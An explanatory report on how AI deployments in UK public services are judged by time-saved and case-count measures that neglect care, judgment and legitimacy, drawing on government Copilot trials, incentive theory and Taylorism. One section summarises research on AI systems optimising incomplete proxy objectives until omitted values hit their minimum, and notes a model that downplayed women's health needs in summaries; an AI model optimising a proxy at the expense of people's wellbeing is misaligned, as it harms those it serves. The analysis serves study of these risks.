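# How productivity measures for AI deployments can crowd out care, judgment and legitimacy

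## What AI deployments are measured by and what the measures leave out

A productivity measure is a figure for output per unit of time or money, such as cases per day or minutes saved per case. Organisations judge AI systems mostly by these figures and by how many staff use the tool. The figures are available within weeks of a launch, and a finance team can multiply them by headcount. But hospitals, councils, benefits offices and call centres also exist to provide care, judgment and legitimacy, which these figures don't measure. Those can shrink when time, money or attention moves towards work that is counted, an effect called crowding out. Factories, hospitals and civil services had this problem long before AI, though some of their targets also did a great deal of good.

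### From a pilot to a budget

Bristol City Council's purchase of an AI scribe is a typical case. An AI scribe is software that records a conversation, such as a medical visit or a social worker's assessment, and drafts the written note. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) describes how the tools spread quickly through the British public sector in 2025. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, claimed that AI could "almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork".

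Bristol City Council's decision record, *Magic Notes AI Transcription Tool* (2025), describes a pilot to find out whether practitioners could save administrative time, and how much. The pilot ended in August 2025. A programme board approved the finance business case on 7 November, and on 19 December the director responsible approved buying Magic Notes, a product of the company Beam, for every operational team in adult social care. The record lists lighter paperwork, better and more consistent assessments and more time with citizens as benefits, but gives no figure for the time saved.

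*Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* reports that practitioners in a 20-person pilot at Somerset Council, another buyer, said they saved around 11 hours a week. In Kent, according to the seller's account on the website of the trade body techUK (2025), 29 practitioners saved an average of seven hours a week, and more than 1,000 staff now use the tool. Social Care Today carries the company's estimate that saving 12 hours a week per social worker nationally would add up to 7,500 years of time annually and save taxpayers more than £2 billion. That is about £267,000 for each year of a social worker's time, unless the company calculated the years using 24-hour days.

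Bristol's record contains no staffing target, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a council employs 100 social workers on 37-hour weeks and accepts Kent's finding, based on 29 people, that the tool saves each worker seven hours a week. That would free 700 hours a week, or about 19 full-time posts. If the council leaves those hours with the social workers, its budget does not change. If it leaves 19 vacancies unfilled instead, the remaining staff have to deliver the seven-hour saving whether or not the tool saves them that much.

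Public announcements often promise that the time AI saves will be used both to cut costs and to provide more care. NHS England is giving Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 505,000 staff after a trial with 30,000 people reported 43 minutes saved per day (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*). *Microsoft rolls out Copilot AI tools* (Hale, 2026) quotes the promise to "reduce costs and create more time for care". Some of the saved time could go to each purpose, but time cut from the payroll cannot also be spent on patients.

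### The common measures

Most deployments rely on some mixture of five measures.

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reported time saved | Staff estimate, in a survey or diary, how long the work would have taken without the tool | Whether the estimate is right, and where the time went |
| Cases per day | The case-management system counts files that staff mark as closed | Whether the decisions were right, and how hard the cases were |
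| Calls closed without a person | The phone or chat system logs contacts that end before a member of staff joins | Whether the caller got an answer or gave up |
| Usage counts | The vendor's dashboard logs active users, prompts or hours recorded | Whether the use helped anyone |
| Cost per case | Accountants divide spending by the number of closed cases | Costs that fall later, or on somebody else |

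A weakness of self-reported time savings is that nobody can observe how long the same work would have taken without the tool. In a UK government trial of AI coding assistants, participants reported saving 56 minutes a day. According to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, the trial's report warned that estimates for different tasks might overlap and that optimism might have inflated them.

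System logs avoid that problem but have others. A phone system records a caller who hung up in frustration the same way as one who got an answer, so if the frustrated caller rings back the next day and hangs up again, the log shows two successes. Cost per case can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a careful decision costs £300 and a hasty one £200. If the hasty one is a wrong refusal and the claimant applies again, the office has spent £400 on one person, but its cost per case is still £200.

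Usage counts, which some employers have turned into a target, are the measure furthest from any result. The official transparency record for the scribe at Newcastle City Council gives the project's scale as up to 6,000 hours of recorded conversation over 12 months. Under the same record, practitioners must review and correct every transcript before anything enters the case file. The number of hours recorded doesn't measure any of that review or correction.

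### Care, judgment and legitimacy

Care is attention to a particular person's needs, and it involves time, listening and continuity. A social worker visits a widower who insists that he is managing, notices an empty fridge, and stays until he admits that he stopped cooking months ago. Judgment is the skill of deciding well in cases that rules and routines do not settle. A benefits officer needs it when a claimant missed a deadline while her son was in intensive care, and the rules excuse lateness for "good reason" without saying what counts. A decision is legitimate when those subject to it have good reason to accept it as fairly and lawfully made, even when it goes against them. A woman whom the council refuses home help may still accept the refusal if the assessor heard her out, accurately recorded what she said, gave reasons and explained how to appeal.

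Some measures do include care, but they count the time it takes as something to reduce. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* reports a 63% reduction in administrative time and "faster assessments". The time to write up an assessment, which is paperwork, fell from four hours to an hour and a half. But the average Care Act conversation, in which a social worker finds out what help an adult needs, fell from 90 minutes to 35, and the council lists this as a gain too. The lost 55 minutes may have been only pauses for note-taking, or they may have been when people mentioned things they had not meant to bring up, and the duration alone doesn't show which.

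Some harms appear months after an assessment. If an assessor misses failing eyesight in March, the person may fall and break a hip in November, and a hospital pays for the treatment, not the council that benefited from the quick assessment. Other harms are small for each person but affect many people. The London School of Economics' *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Gemma, a Google model since overtaken by newer ones, played down women's physical and mental health needs relative to men's when it summarised case notes. A single summary may not look wrong enough for anyone to complain, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares a large number of them.

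What counts as good work also depends on the case. Thirty-five minutes may be ample for someone who needs a grab rail and useless for someone with early dementia, so an average of the two describes neither. Much good work also goes unrecorded because no system logs the fall that a handrail prevented or the appeal that a clear explanation made unnecessary. Even the number of appeals is ambiguous, since it can be low because decisions are fair or because people have given up.

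### Proxies, targets and gaming

All five measures in the table are proxies, countable things that stand in for what is actually wanted. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses a chain, borrowed from programme evaluation, that runs from an organisation's resources, through its activities, to outcomes in people's lives. Staff time is a resource and closed cases are an activity, so a gain in either may or may not lead to better outcomes. The paper gives examples of both results from education. Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out seems to have had little or no effect on how pupils did, whereas data-driven advising at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a randomised trial.

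A proxy can be useful for years while people only monitor it. Trouble tends to start when it becomes a target, a level that people or organisations are rewarded for reaching or penalised for missing. A target gives staff a reason for gaming, which means improving the figure without improving what it stands for. For example, a team that must show hours saved can do so by pasting the scribe's drafts into the file unread.

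Two statements of this problem date from the mid-1970s. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, wrote in 1976 that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more likely the indicator is to be corrupted and "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

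Campbell's law goes further than Goodhart's, though people often treat them as the same. Goodhart's law is about a measure that stops tracking what it used to track once it becomes a target, while Campbell's also covers the damage to the work being measured. If social workers whose budget depends on hours saved give generous estimates, the council has a bad statistic but its clients are no worse off. If the social workers cut visits short to save those hours, the statistic may be accurate, but clients get less time with them.

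### The UK government's Copilot trials

The best-documented figure for time saved by AI in British government is for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, the Government Digital Service, which runs shared technology for UK departments, gave licences to 20,000 officials in a dozen organisations. Its report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), put the average saving at 26 minutes a day per user, or 13 days a year.

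The 26-minute figure came from a survey question. Participants chose a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and analysts took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged. About 7,100 people answered, a little over a third of those with licences. Only 2% of them had not used Copilot at all, while the usage dashboard showed roughly a fifth of licence holders inactive over the previous 30 days. Respondents were therefore probably keener than non-respondents, and 26 minutes is probably too high for the whole group. The Government Digital Service advised reading the savings alongside other research on what such figures are worth. Ministers were less cautious. A written statement to UK Parliament (2025) described the methodology as "robust". Nine of the 12 departments kept their licences, and the government has since expanded to 31,000, according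 to Microsoft's *AI Data Drop*.

One participant, the Department for Business and Trade, ran its own evaluation of its 1,000 Copilot licences. The department had reason to hope for a large time saving, because the government was seeking £5.5 billion of efficiency savings that year. Laing (2024) cited that figure in *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT* as context for the department's in-house AI tool. The evaluators asked staff to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also asked two questions that most surveys skip, whether staff had used what Copilot produced and whether they would have done the task at all without it. The evaluators counted the time as a loss if staff had thrown the output away or had done the task only because they had the tool.

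In *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the correction cut the average saving on a data analysis task from 2 hours to 0.6. The saving on slides fell from 0.8 hours to nothing, and image generation went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour. The saving on drafting documents fell only slightly, from 1.5 hours to 1.3. The evaluators then watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used it. Copilot users made slides in under 11 minutes, compared with 18.5 for the others, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy while the others scored 5. They also summarised reports more accurately and in less than a third of the time. With only one or two people per task, these scores are weak evidence, but a measure of minutes saved would have counted both tasks as successes.

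The department's best-known finding is that it had no robust evidence that the time saved was raising productivity. This does not show that productivity did not rise, because the evaluators state that the question "was not a key aim" and that they collected little data on it. Colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement, but the evaluators interviewed only six of them.

The two evaluations also give very different impressions of how much people used the same product in the same months. The cross-government adoption rate, about 80%, counts anyone who used Copilot at least once in 30 days. In the Department for Business and Trade, 64% of licence holders used it in a given week and about 30% on a given working day. The average user there took 72 actions in 63 working days, a little over one a day. Some of the gap may be a real difference between departments, but much of it surely comes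 from the choice of time window.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (January 2026) used a stronger design. It surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without licences, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The estimate was 10 to 12 minutes before the analysts adjusted for interest in AI. They attribute the difference to enthusiasts spending longer on the tasks in the survey anyway, which would make a raw comparison understate the saving. That is plausible, but the department took no measurements before the trial. It recorded interest in AI only after people had been using Copilot for months, and the tool may itself have changed that interest, so I would not rely on the higher figure.

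The headline figure of 19 minutes also looks like a saving per task. The evaluation gives separate estimates for eight routine tasks, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching, and these average 19. Added together, they come to more than two and a half hours a day, a third of a working day, which is hard to believe of Copilot in early 2025. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so these numbers are not a good guide to the tool now, but a new survey with the same questions would have the same problems.

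When asked what they did with the time, 89% of those users said they put it into other work tasks. The trial covered only head-office staff. Nobody who deals with claimants in a Jobcentre had a licence, so the trial could not have detected an effect on care.

Evaluations also tend to come late. The same business department tested its own chatbot, Redbox, until March 2025, but *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) came out in September 2026, two months after a new ministry replaced the department.

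### What published evaluations cover

Research on AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, has a similar gap. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 academic and industry papers from January 2023 to April 2025 and recorded the kinds of measure each used. Technical measures, such as accuracy and speed, appeared in 83% of the papers, and safety and governance measures in 53%. Human-centred measures, such as trust and usability, and economic measures, such as time and cost savings, each appeared in 30%. Only 15% combined technical with human-centred measures, and 5% tracked any measure over time.

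These percentages are rough. The review also reports technical measures in 96% of the academic papers and 87% of the industry ones, which cannot combine to make 83% overall. Its accounts of failed deployments in hospitals, banks and shops come second-hand from other publications, so they illustrate the argument more than they test it. But the coding was generous, since a paper needed only one measure of a given kind to count, and it counted as human-centred even if a language model had stood in for the human users.

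The human-centred category also consists almost entirely of measures of the people who operate the system, so a patient or claimant would rarely appear in it. Work on AI scribes has the same bias. Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that interviews with 39 social workers in 17 councils found that assessments of the tools put efficiency ahead of people-centred outcomes. University of Oxford researchers studying scribes in general practice call the evidence on longer-term effects and on patients' views scarce. In social care, *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes the perspectives of the public, whose conversations the software records, as "heavily underexplored".

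## Why effort moves to the work that is counted

Once pay, promotion or staffing depends on a productivity measure, staff have a reason to spend more time on whatever raises it, which leaves less time for other work. Economists worked out this logic in the early 1990s. Their argument applies to conscientious nurses and social workers too, because it doesn't assume that anybody is lazy or dishonest.

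### A worker with several tasks

In the older textbook model, an employee has one task. The employer cannot see how hard she works, only a result that also depends on luck, so it ties part of her pay to the result. A bigger reward brings more effort, and its main drawback is that bad luck can cut her income. This model does not easily explain why so many employers pay fixed salaries.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why effort moves to the work that is counted, using a model in which an employee has several tasks. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill what the tests cover. Both can be right, because a reward for one task changes how much people work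 and what they work on.

The paper's starkest result concerns a householder who hires a building contractor. Finishing on time is easy to check, but courtesy and attention to detail are not. The model makes three assumptions:

- A job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing to the householder, however quick it is.
- An hour spent on detail tires the contractor exactly as much as an hour spent on speed.
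- The contractor will put in a certain number of hours for a fixed fee, since most people don't mind working up to a point.

With a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to prefer one use of his hours to another, so he divides them as the householder asks. If the householder adds a bonus for finishing early, only the hours spent on speed earn extra money, so the contractor spends them all on speed and the job is worthless. This happens however small the bonus is and however accurately the householder can measure speed, so the best contract has no bonus.

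Real bonuses rarely destroy all attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a general formula for two tasks of which only one is measurable. In slightly simplified notation, the best reward for a unit of the measurable task is:

(B₁ − B₂ × D) ÷ (1 + N)

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measurable work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of other work. D is how much other work each extra unit of measurable work displaces. In the paper, D is C₁₂/C₂₂, a ratio of second derivatives of the worker's cost of effort. N grows with the noise in the measure and with the worker's dislike of risk, and a larger N brings the reward closer to zero.

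Suppose the measure has no noise (N = 0), an extra hour of test preparation is worth 3 to a school, and an extra hour of class discussion is worth 4. If each hour of preparation displaces half an hour of discussion, the best reward is 3 − 4 × ½, or 1. If it displaces a full hour, the best reward is −1, so the school should discourage test preparation even though it has some value.

By the same formula, a strong reward is safe when the counted work helps the uncounted work or takes no time from it. If test preparation makes discussion easier, so that each hour of it brings an extra half-hour of discussion, D is −½ and the best reward rises to 5, more than the preparation is worth by itself. An AI scribe could work like this if a good transcript helps a social worker prepare for the next visit. If the teacher has idle hours, preparation displaces nothing, so D is zero and the reward can be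 the full 3. A council team with spare time can also close more cases without shortening visits, but a team that has given up 19 posts in return for a promised time saving probably has no spare time.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers rarely pay by the piece, and that those that do often monitor quality carefully. McDonald's and Burger King franchisees keep at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In their model, the difference comes from ownership. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant bears the long-term loss, so a strong reward for sales is less dangerous. These patterns fit the theory but don't test it, because the companies also choose which restaurants to franchise.

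For job design, the paper recommends giving the measurable tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and the rest to someone on a fixed salary. An organisation could apply this to AI by leaving the countable work to software and not judging its staff by anything countable. That would depend on staff using their freedom well, as they seem to have done in Nigeria's civil service, where organisations that allowed officials more autonomy completed more projects. The two kinds of work would also have to be separable, which they are not when a social worker notices a contradiction while writing up an assessment.

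A measure can track the goal closely and still be bad to reward. The economist George Baker showed in 1992 that a measure's value as an incentive depends on how it responds to the worker's choices. Suppose the social workers who save the most time with an AI scribe also write the best notes, because experienced staff are good at both. If a social worker spends ten minutes checking a draft after a visit, the note improves but she saves less time. A target for minutes saved would therefore give her a reason not to check, despite the correlation across staff. Likewise, under a mandate to send an AI tool 200 queries, a pointless query counts as much as a useful one.

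### What happens when AI speeds up the counted task

Take a benefits officer who divides an eight-hour day between casework (m hours) and care (c hours), which here means listening to claimants and following up on their problems. She closes p cases per hour of casework and divides her day so as to maximise:

2pm + 8√c

Each closed case is worth 2 points to her, perhaps as a bonus or a manager's approval. She values care herself, and c hours of it are worth 8√c points to her. The square root means the first hour matters more to her than the fifth. An extra hour of casework closes p cases, which brings 2p points, and an extra hour of care brings about 4/√c. She does best when the two are equal, which gives c = 4/p².

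Without AI, she closes one case an hour. She spends four hours on cases and four on care, and closes four cases. An AI tool then raises her speed to 1.5 cases an hour. She cuts her time on care to 1.78 hours and closes 9.33 cases.

The tool made her 50% faster, but her output rose by 133%. If she had kept spending four hours on care, she would have closed six cases. She closed the other 3.33 in the 2.22 hours she took away from claimants. A manager who credits the whole increase to the AI is counting cases she closed by cutting care as a productivity gain from the tool.

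Now suppose her employer sets a quota of four cases a day and gives no reward for exceeding it. She meets the quota in 2.67 hours and spends the other 5.33 on care, more than she did before the tool arrived.

| Arrangement | Hours on cases | Hours on care | Cases closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, 2 points per case | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AI, 2 points per case | 6.22 | 1.78 | 9.33 |
| AI, 1.33 points per case | 4 | 4 | 6 |
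| AI, quota of 4 and nothing beyond it | 2.67 | 5.33 | 4 |

The same tool has opposite results under the reward per case and the quota because it has two effects. She can close the same number of cases in fewer hours, but each hour she spends with a claimant now means giving up 3 points' worth of cases instead of 2. Under the reward per case, the second effect is stronger, so she spends the freed time on more cases. Under the quota, a fifth case earns nothing, so once she has closed four she gives up no points by spending time with claimants, and she uses the freed time for that.

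Some arrangements fall in between. If the employer cuts the reward to 1.33 points per case when the tool arrives, an hour of casework earns what it did before, so she still spends four hours on care and closes six cases. She would do the same if each extra case counted for less than the one before in the right proportion, for example if her reward were 8 times the natural logarithm of her case count instead of 2 points per case. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how quickly the reward for each extra case falls.

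The quota protects care only while it stays low. At six cases a day, time for care falls back to four hours, and at eight it falls to 2.67. Leaving vacancies unfilled has the same effect as raising the quota, because the remaining staff have to handle the same cases. The quota also leaves some people waiting even though the officer had time to close their cases. Someone who cannot pay the rent until a decision arrives may prefer a quick officer to a kind one, and the calculation does not determine how to weigh speed against kindness.

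### Objectives that leave something out

The officer kept 1.78 hours for care because she valued it. Without the 8√c term, she would spend all eight hours on casework, close 12 cases and give no care. Software that optimises a case count will likewise give no care unless somebody puts care into its objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems to people drafting a contract, who also lose some of what they want when they turn it into terms that somebody can apply.

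Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when a system optimises an objective that omits some of the things people value. Their model treats these things as attributes of the world, all of them good. Each attribute has a minimum level, and because resources are limited, raising one eventually means lowering another.

Their first theorem states that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise one that is counted, so the optimisation would not have settled.

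Their example is a system that recommends posts and videos. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the scores on these four. The sum of the squared scores is capped at 100 to represent users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are hard, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

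Suppose that no score can go below zero and that the feed starts at 4.5 on each of its four attributes, a total of 18. Because some attention is still unused, the system can at first raise revenue and engagement, the two attributes in its objective, without lowering diversity or well-being. The total rises to 19.9, and somebody who checked at this point would report a success. After that, the system can gain only by taking from diversity and well-being. It finishes with 7.07 each on revenue and engagement and zero on the other two, a total of 14.1.

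In their second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or bad, which tends to hold when each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the last. Second, the minimum possible level of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. The first condition holds exactly when, for any level of value and any fixed objective that leaves something out, optimisation will eventually push total value below that level if that minimum is low enough. In an office, hours of care cannot go below zero, but a patient's health can decline a long way.

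Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions are both too weak and too strong. They are too weak because optimisation can still improve the outcome when the floor is high. If the feed starts at 3 on each attribute, a total of 12, the same optimisation raises the total to 14.1. They are too strong because they exclude every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can do harm in those cases too.

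Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Optimising the proxy all the way must then leave people worse off than they started. The feed that starts at 18 meets the condition, because no feed with zero community well-being can score above 17.3. For a hospital or a benefits office, the corresponding test is whether the best conceivable service with no care in it would be worse than the present one. That is easy to answer for most hospitals, but the result only describes where optimisation ends, not how long it takes to get there.

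Measuring the missing attribute may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant agent whose objective includes accurate measures of both meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective weights them wrongly, the agent can still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. An office that adds a client survey to its case count has the same problem if the survey carries almost no weight.

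Optimising an imperfect proxy weakly is safer than optimising it strongly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its own model, that an imperfect proxy can improve on the status quo if the system pursuing it has sufficiently limited capabilities. In that model, a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what people want. The case count was a tolerable proxy when the officer handled one case an hour and a much worse one at 1.5.

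Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing the omitted attributes, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. The other is to revise the objective at regular intervals and limit how fast the system can change things between revisions. Neth objects that both require knowledge of the attributes that were too hard to measure, and prefers a cruder rule of optimising the best available proxy and stopping when things start getting worse. That rule works only if somebody notices the decline, and Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found that few evaluations of AI agents track any measure over time.

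### When checking costs more than doing

In principle, somebody could notice this shift by checking the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that this will become harder, because AI is lowering the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it. Computing power and accumulated knowledge make automation cheaper, and any task that people can reduce to a metric can be automated. The cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience, which don't scale as easily. The paper calls the distance between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check the measurability gap.

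Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify is the worrying case. A firm that deploys AI there gets the benefit of the output, while other people bear much of the losses from its errors, so deployment can be rational for the firm but harmful overall. Catalini and colleagues call the result "counterfeit utility", output that scores well on the measures but doesn't deliver what people wanted. An AI scribe can draft the note for a 45-minute medical visit almost at once, but checking it properly against the recording takes another 45 minutes, so the number of finished notes will rise long before anyone knows how many are accurate.

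This argument is theoretical, and its conclusions follow from the assumed paths of the two costs. Its weakest part is the assumption that verification stays expensive, which poorly describes some work, such as software that a computer can test against a specification. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the checker tends to share the blind spots of the system it checks. How far that is true must vary by task, and researchers could measure it. The argument is more convincing for care and legitimacy, where the evidence is often a conversation that only two people heard.

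Checking can also take more effort than it is worth to the individual worker. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), also a theoretical paper, models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In its illustrative settings, the AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker 75%. For a worker who rarely spots the AI's mistakes and needs 2 units of effort to do a task, handing the work over unchecked is worth 3.1, compared with 2.5 for doing it herself. The value to her employer, which has more at stake in a wrong answer, falls from 6.9 to 4.9. For a colleague who is good at spotting mistakes, checking is worth the effort, and the employer's value rises to about 8.6. A count of finished tasks would show no difference between the two workers.

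### Writing for an AI judge

AI is also starting to assess people's work, which makes it possible to score work that used to be too expensive to assess. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested whether people work differently when AI is the judge. In November 2024 they recruited 208 people in the United States through Prolific and asked each to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of daily life. Participants knew that the judge would look for interest, effort and accuracy, and that a caption in the top 30% for its picture would earn a dollar. The researchers told about half of them that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the others that a person would, and kept everything else the same.

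The people writing for ChatGPT averaged 251 characters per caption, compared with 229 in the other group. They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4%, which suggests they got more outside help.

The results on quality depend on who graded the captions and whether length is held constant. ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption, regardless of its official judge. ChatGPT gave higher marks to captions written for a human judge, 6.32 out of 9 against 6.05. The students slightly preferred captions written for ChatGPT, by 5.07 to 4.97, mostly because those were longer and more often contained pasted text, both of which the students liked. Among captions of the same length, ChatGPT and the students both gave lower grades to those written for ChatGPT, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation.

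Participants judged by ChatGPT wrote more, and their writing was worse for a given length, which fits the idea that effort moves towards quantity. But the choice of judge affected length, so comparing work of equal length doesn't show whether the work got worse overall. By the students' raw grades, it did not. The experiment also did not vary the reward. The multitask model explains the participants' behaviour if they guessed that a machine would be more impressed by length or would mind pasted text less. They may also have simply cared less. When asked how happy a high score from their judge made them, leaving the money aside, participants with a human judge averaged 4.41 out of 5 and those with ChatGPT averaged 4.09.

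Employers will still be tempted to use AI, because grading all the captions with it cost $11.67 and took about a day of a researcher's time, while the three students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480.

### Do rewards weaken motivation?

The multitask model takes people's motives as given, whereas a rival account from psychology is that rewards change them. In 1971 Edward Deci published experiments in which he paid some students for solving puzzles, stopped paying them, and watched what they did when free to choose. They spent less time on the puzzles than students who had never been paid. Deci's explanation was that payment had weakened their intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, describe how the experiments challenged the behaviourism of the day, which explained what people do by external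 rewards and punishments.

Psychologists have argued about the finding ever since. A 1994 review that pooled earlier experiments concluded that the effect was minimal and hardly mattered for schools. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) reply that the review was seriously flawed and that their own 1999 pooled analysis shows it was wrong. They are a party to the dispute, so their verdict deserves some caution.

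In *Pay Enough* (1998), the economists Gneezy and Rustichini found that among people they paid, those who got more performed better, but people who received a small payment did worse than people who received nothing. The vast majority of the participants who had to choose the payments wrongly expected a larger payment always to be the better incentive, so a manager's confidence in a small bonus is not much evidence that it works. In a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, Gneezy and Rustichini add that motivation falls significantly only when the reward depends on performance, not when pay is fixed. Both accounts can therefore justify a salary, though for different reasons.

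The two accounts differ on whether a reward changes the 8 in the officer's formula, 8√c. In the multitask model, it stays at 8. If rewards weaken motivation, a reward for closing cases might reduce it to 6. With the AI tool and 2 points per case, care would then fall to one hour instead of 1.78. An observer who saw only that care had fallen could not tell which account was right.

Withdrawing or reducing the reward would help to tell the two explanations apart. If the employer cuts the reward to 1.33 points per case, the multitask model predicts that care will return to four hours. But if the officer's own motivation has dropped to 6, care will recover only to 2.25 hours. There is some evidence from outside the workplace that the damage can last. Uno and Takahashi, in a Japanese review of Gneezy and Rustichini's work, describe an earlier study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which a penalty crowded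 out people's existing motivation and removing the penalty did not restore it.

The two accounts also differ on jobs with a single task. The multitask model predicts that a reward will not harm the work, because there is no other task to lose effort, while the motivation account allows a small reward to make the work worse, as Gneezy and Rustichini found. If rewards reduce motivation, the people who start with the most of it should have the most to lose. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (2023) tested that prediction on members of the public, measuring their motivation before, during and after payment.

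A similar design would work for an AI deployment. An organisation could give every team the same tool, randomly choose which teams are rewarded for cases closed, and withdraw the reward after some months. Observers who don't know which teams were rewarded would rate a sample of visits throughout. The British Copilot trials compared people with and without the tool but did not vary any reward, so they cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

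## Timed tasks and the loss of judgment, from Taylor's factories to AI

Rewarding counted work changes how people divide their day, but they still decide how to do each job. Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who died in 1915, wanted managers to decide that as well. In his method, which he called scientific management, he split jobs into small movements, timed each one and had workers follow written instructions. Organisations use part of this method when they split an official's job into tasks and credit an AI tool with the minutes it saves on each.

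### How Taylor timed a job

Early in his career, Taylor worked at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia, where the men worked slowly on purpose. Drury (1915) explains in *Scientific Management*, an early history of the movement, that Midvale paid by the piece, and the men feared that managers would cut the rate per piece if they learned how much a man could produce. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A good result this year raises next year's target, which gives staff a reason to hold back. Taylor blamed the slow work on managers not knowing what a day's work was, so he set out to measure it.

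Taylor's *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) gives the procedure in five steps:

1. Find 10 or 15 people who are especially good at the job, preferably at different firms.
2. Record the exact series of movements that each of them makes, and the tools they use.
3. Time every movement with a stopwatch and pick the quickest way of making it.
4. Drop the movements that are slow or useless.
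5. Join the quickest movements and the best tools into a single sequence.

Everybody in the factory then learned that sequence, which remained the standard until somebody found a quicker one. A planning department wrote an instruction card for each piece of work. For a lathe, the card gave the depth and speed of every cut, the time allowed and the pay. Taylor wrote in *Shop Management* (1903) that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop". He replaced the single foreman with eight specialised bosses, four of them in the planning room.

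He also changed how the men were paid. In 1884 Midvale's machinists were turning four or five of a certain steel forging a day, at 50 cents each. Taylor timed the parts of the job and decided that ten a day were possible. He then paid 35 cents per forging to a man who made ten and 25 cents per forging to a man who made fewer. Nine forgings earned $2.25 and ten earned $3.50, so making the tenth added $1.25 to a man's pay. The men who understood the work made ten almost every day for more than a decade, and the cost of wages and machine time fell from $1.17 per forging to 69 cents.

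Before Taylor's system, a machinist chose his own tool, set the speed of his lathe, planned the order of his cuts and eased off when he was tired. Under it, the timing study and the card fixed the tool, the speed and the order of cuts, and he lost pay if he eased off. Taylor said openly that his rules were meant to "replace the judgment of the individual workman". When he left the Bethlehem Steel Company, about 95% of the men on bonus at its roughing machines, which make the first heavy cuts, were former labourers. This was a promotion for the labourers, but the rules meant that the factory needed fewer trained machinists.

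### Where the rules did better

Some of the judgment that Taylor removed was not very good. The right speed for cutting metal depends on 12 factors, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. Taylor and his colleagues studied them for 26 years, in at least 30,000 experiments, and put the results into a slide rule that a mechanic could use in half a minute. In one shop that had made the same machine for more than ten years, they took a lathe that a first-class mechanic had been running and, using these methods, did the same jobs two and a half to nine times as fast. Part of the gain came from new pulleys and better tools, which the mechanic had no power to order.

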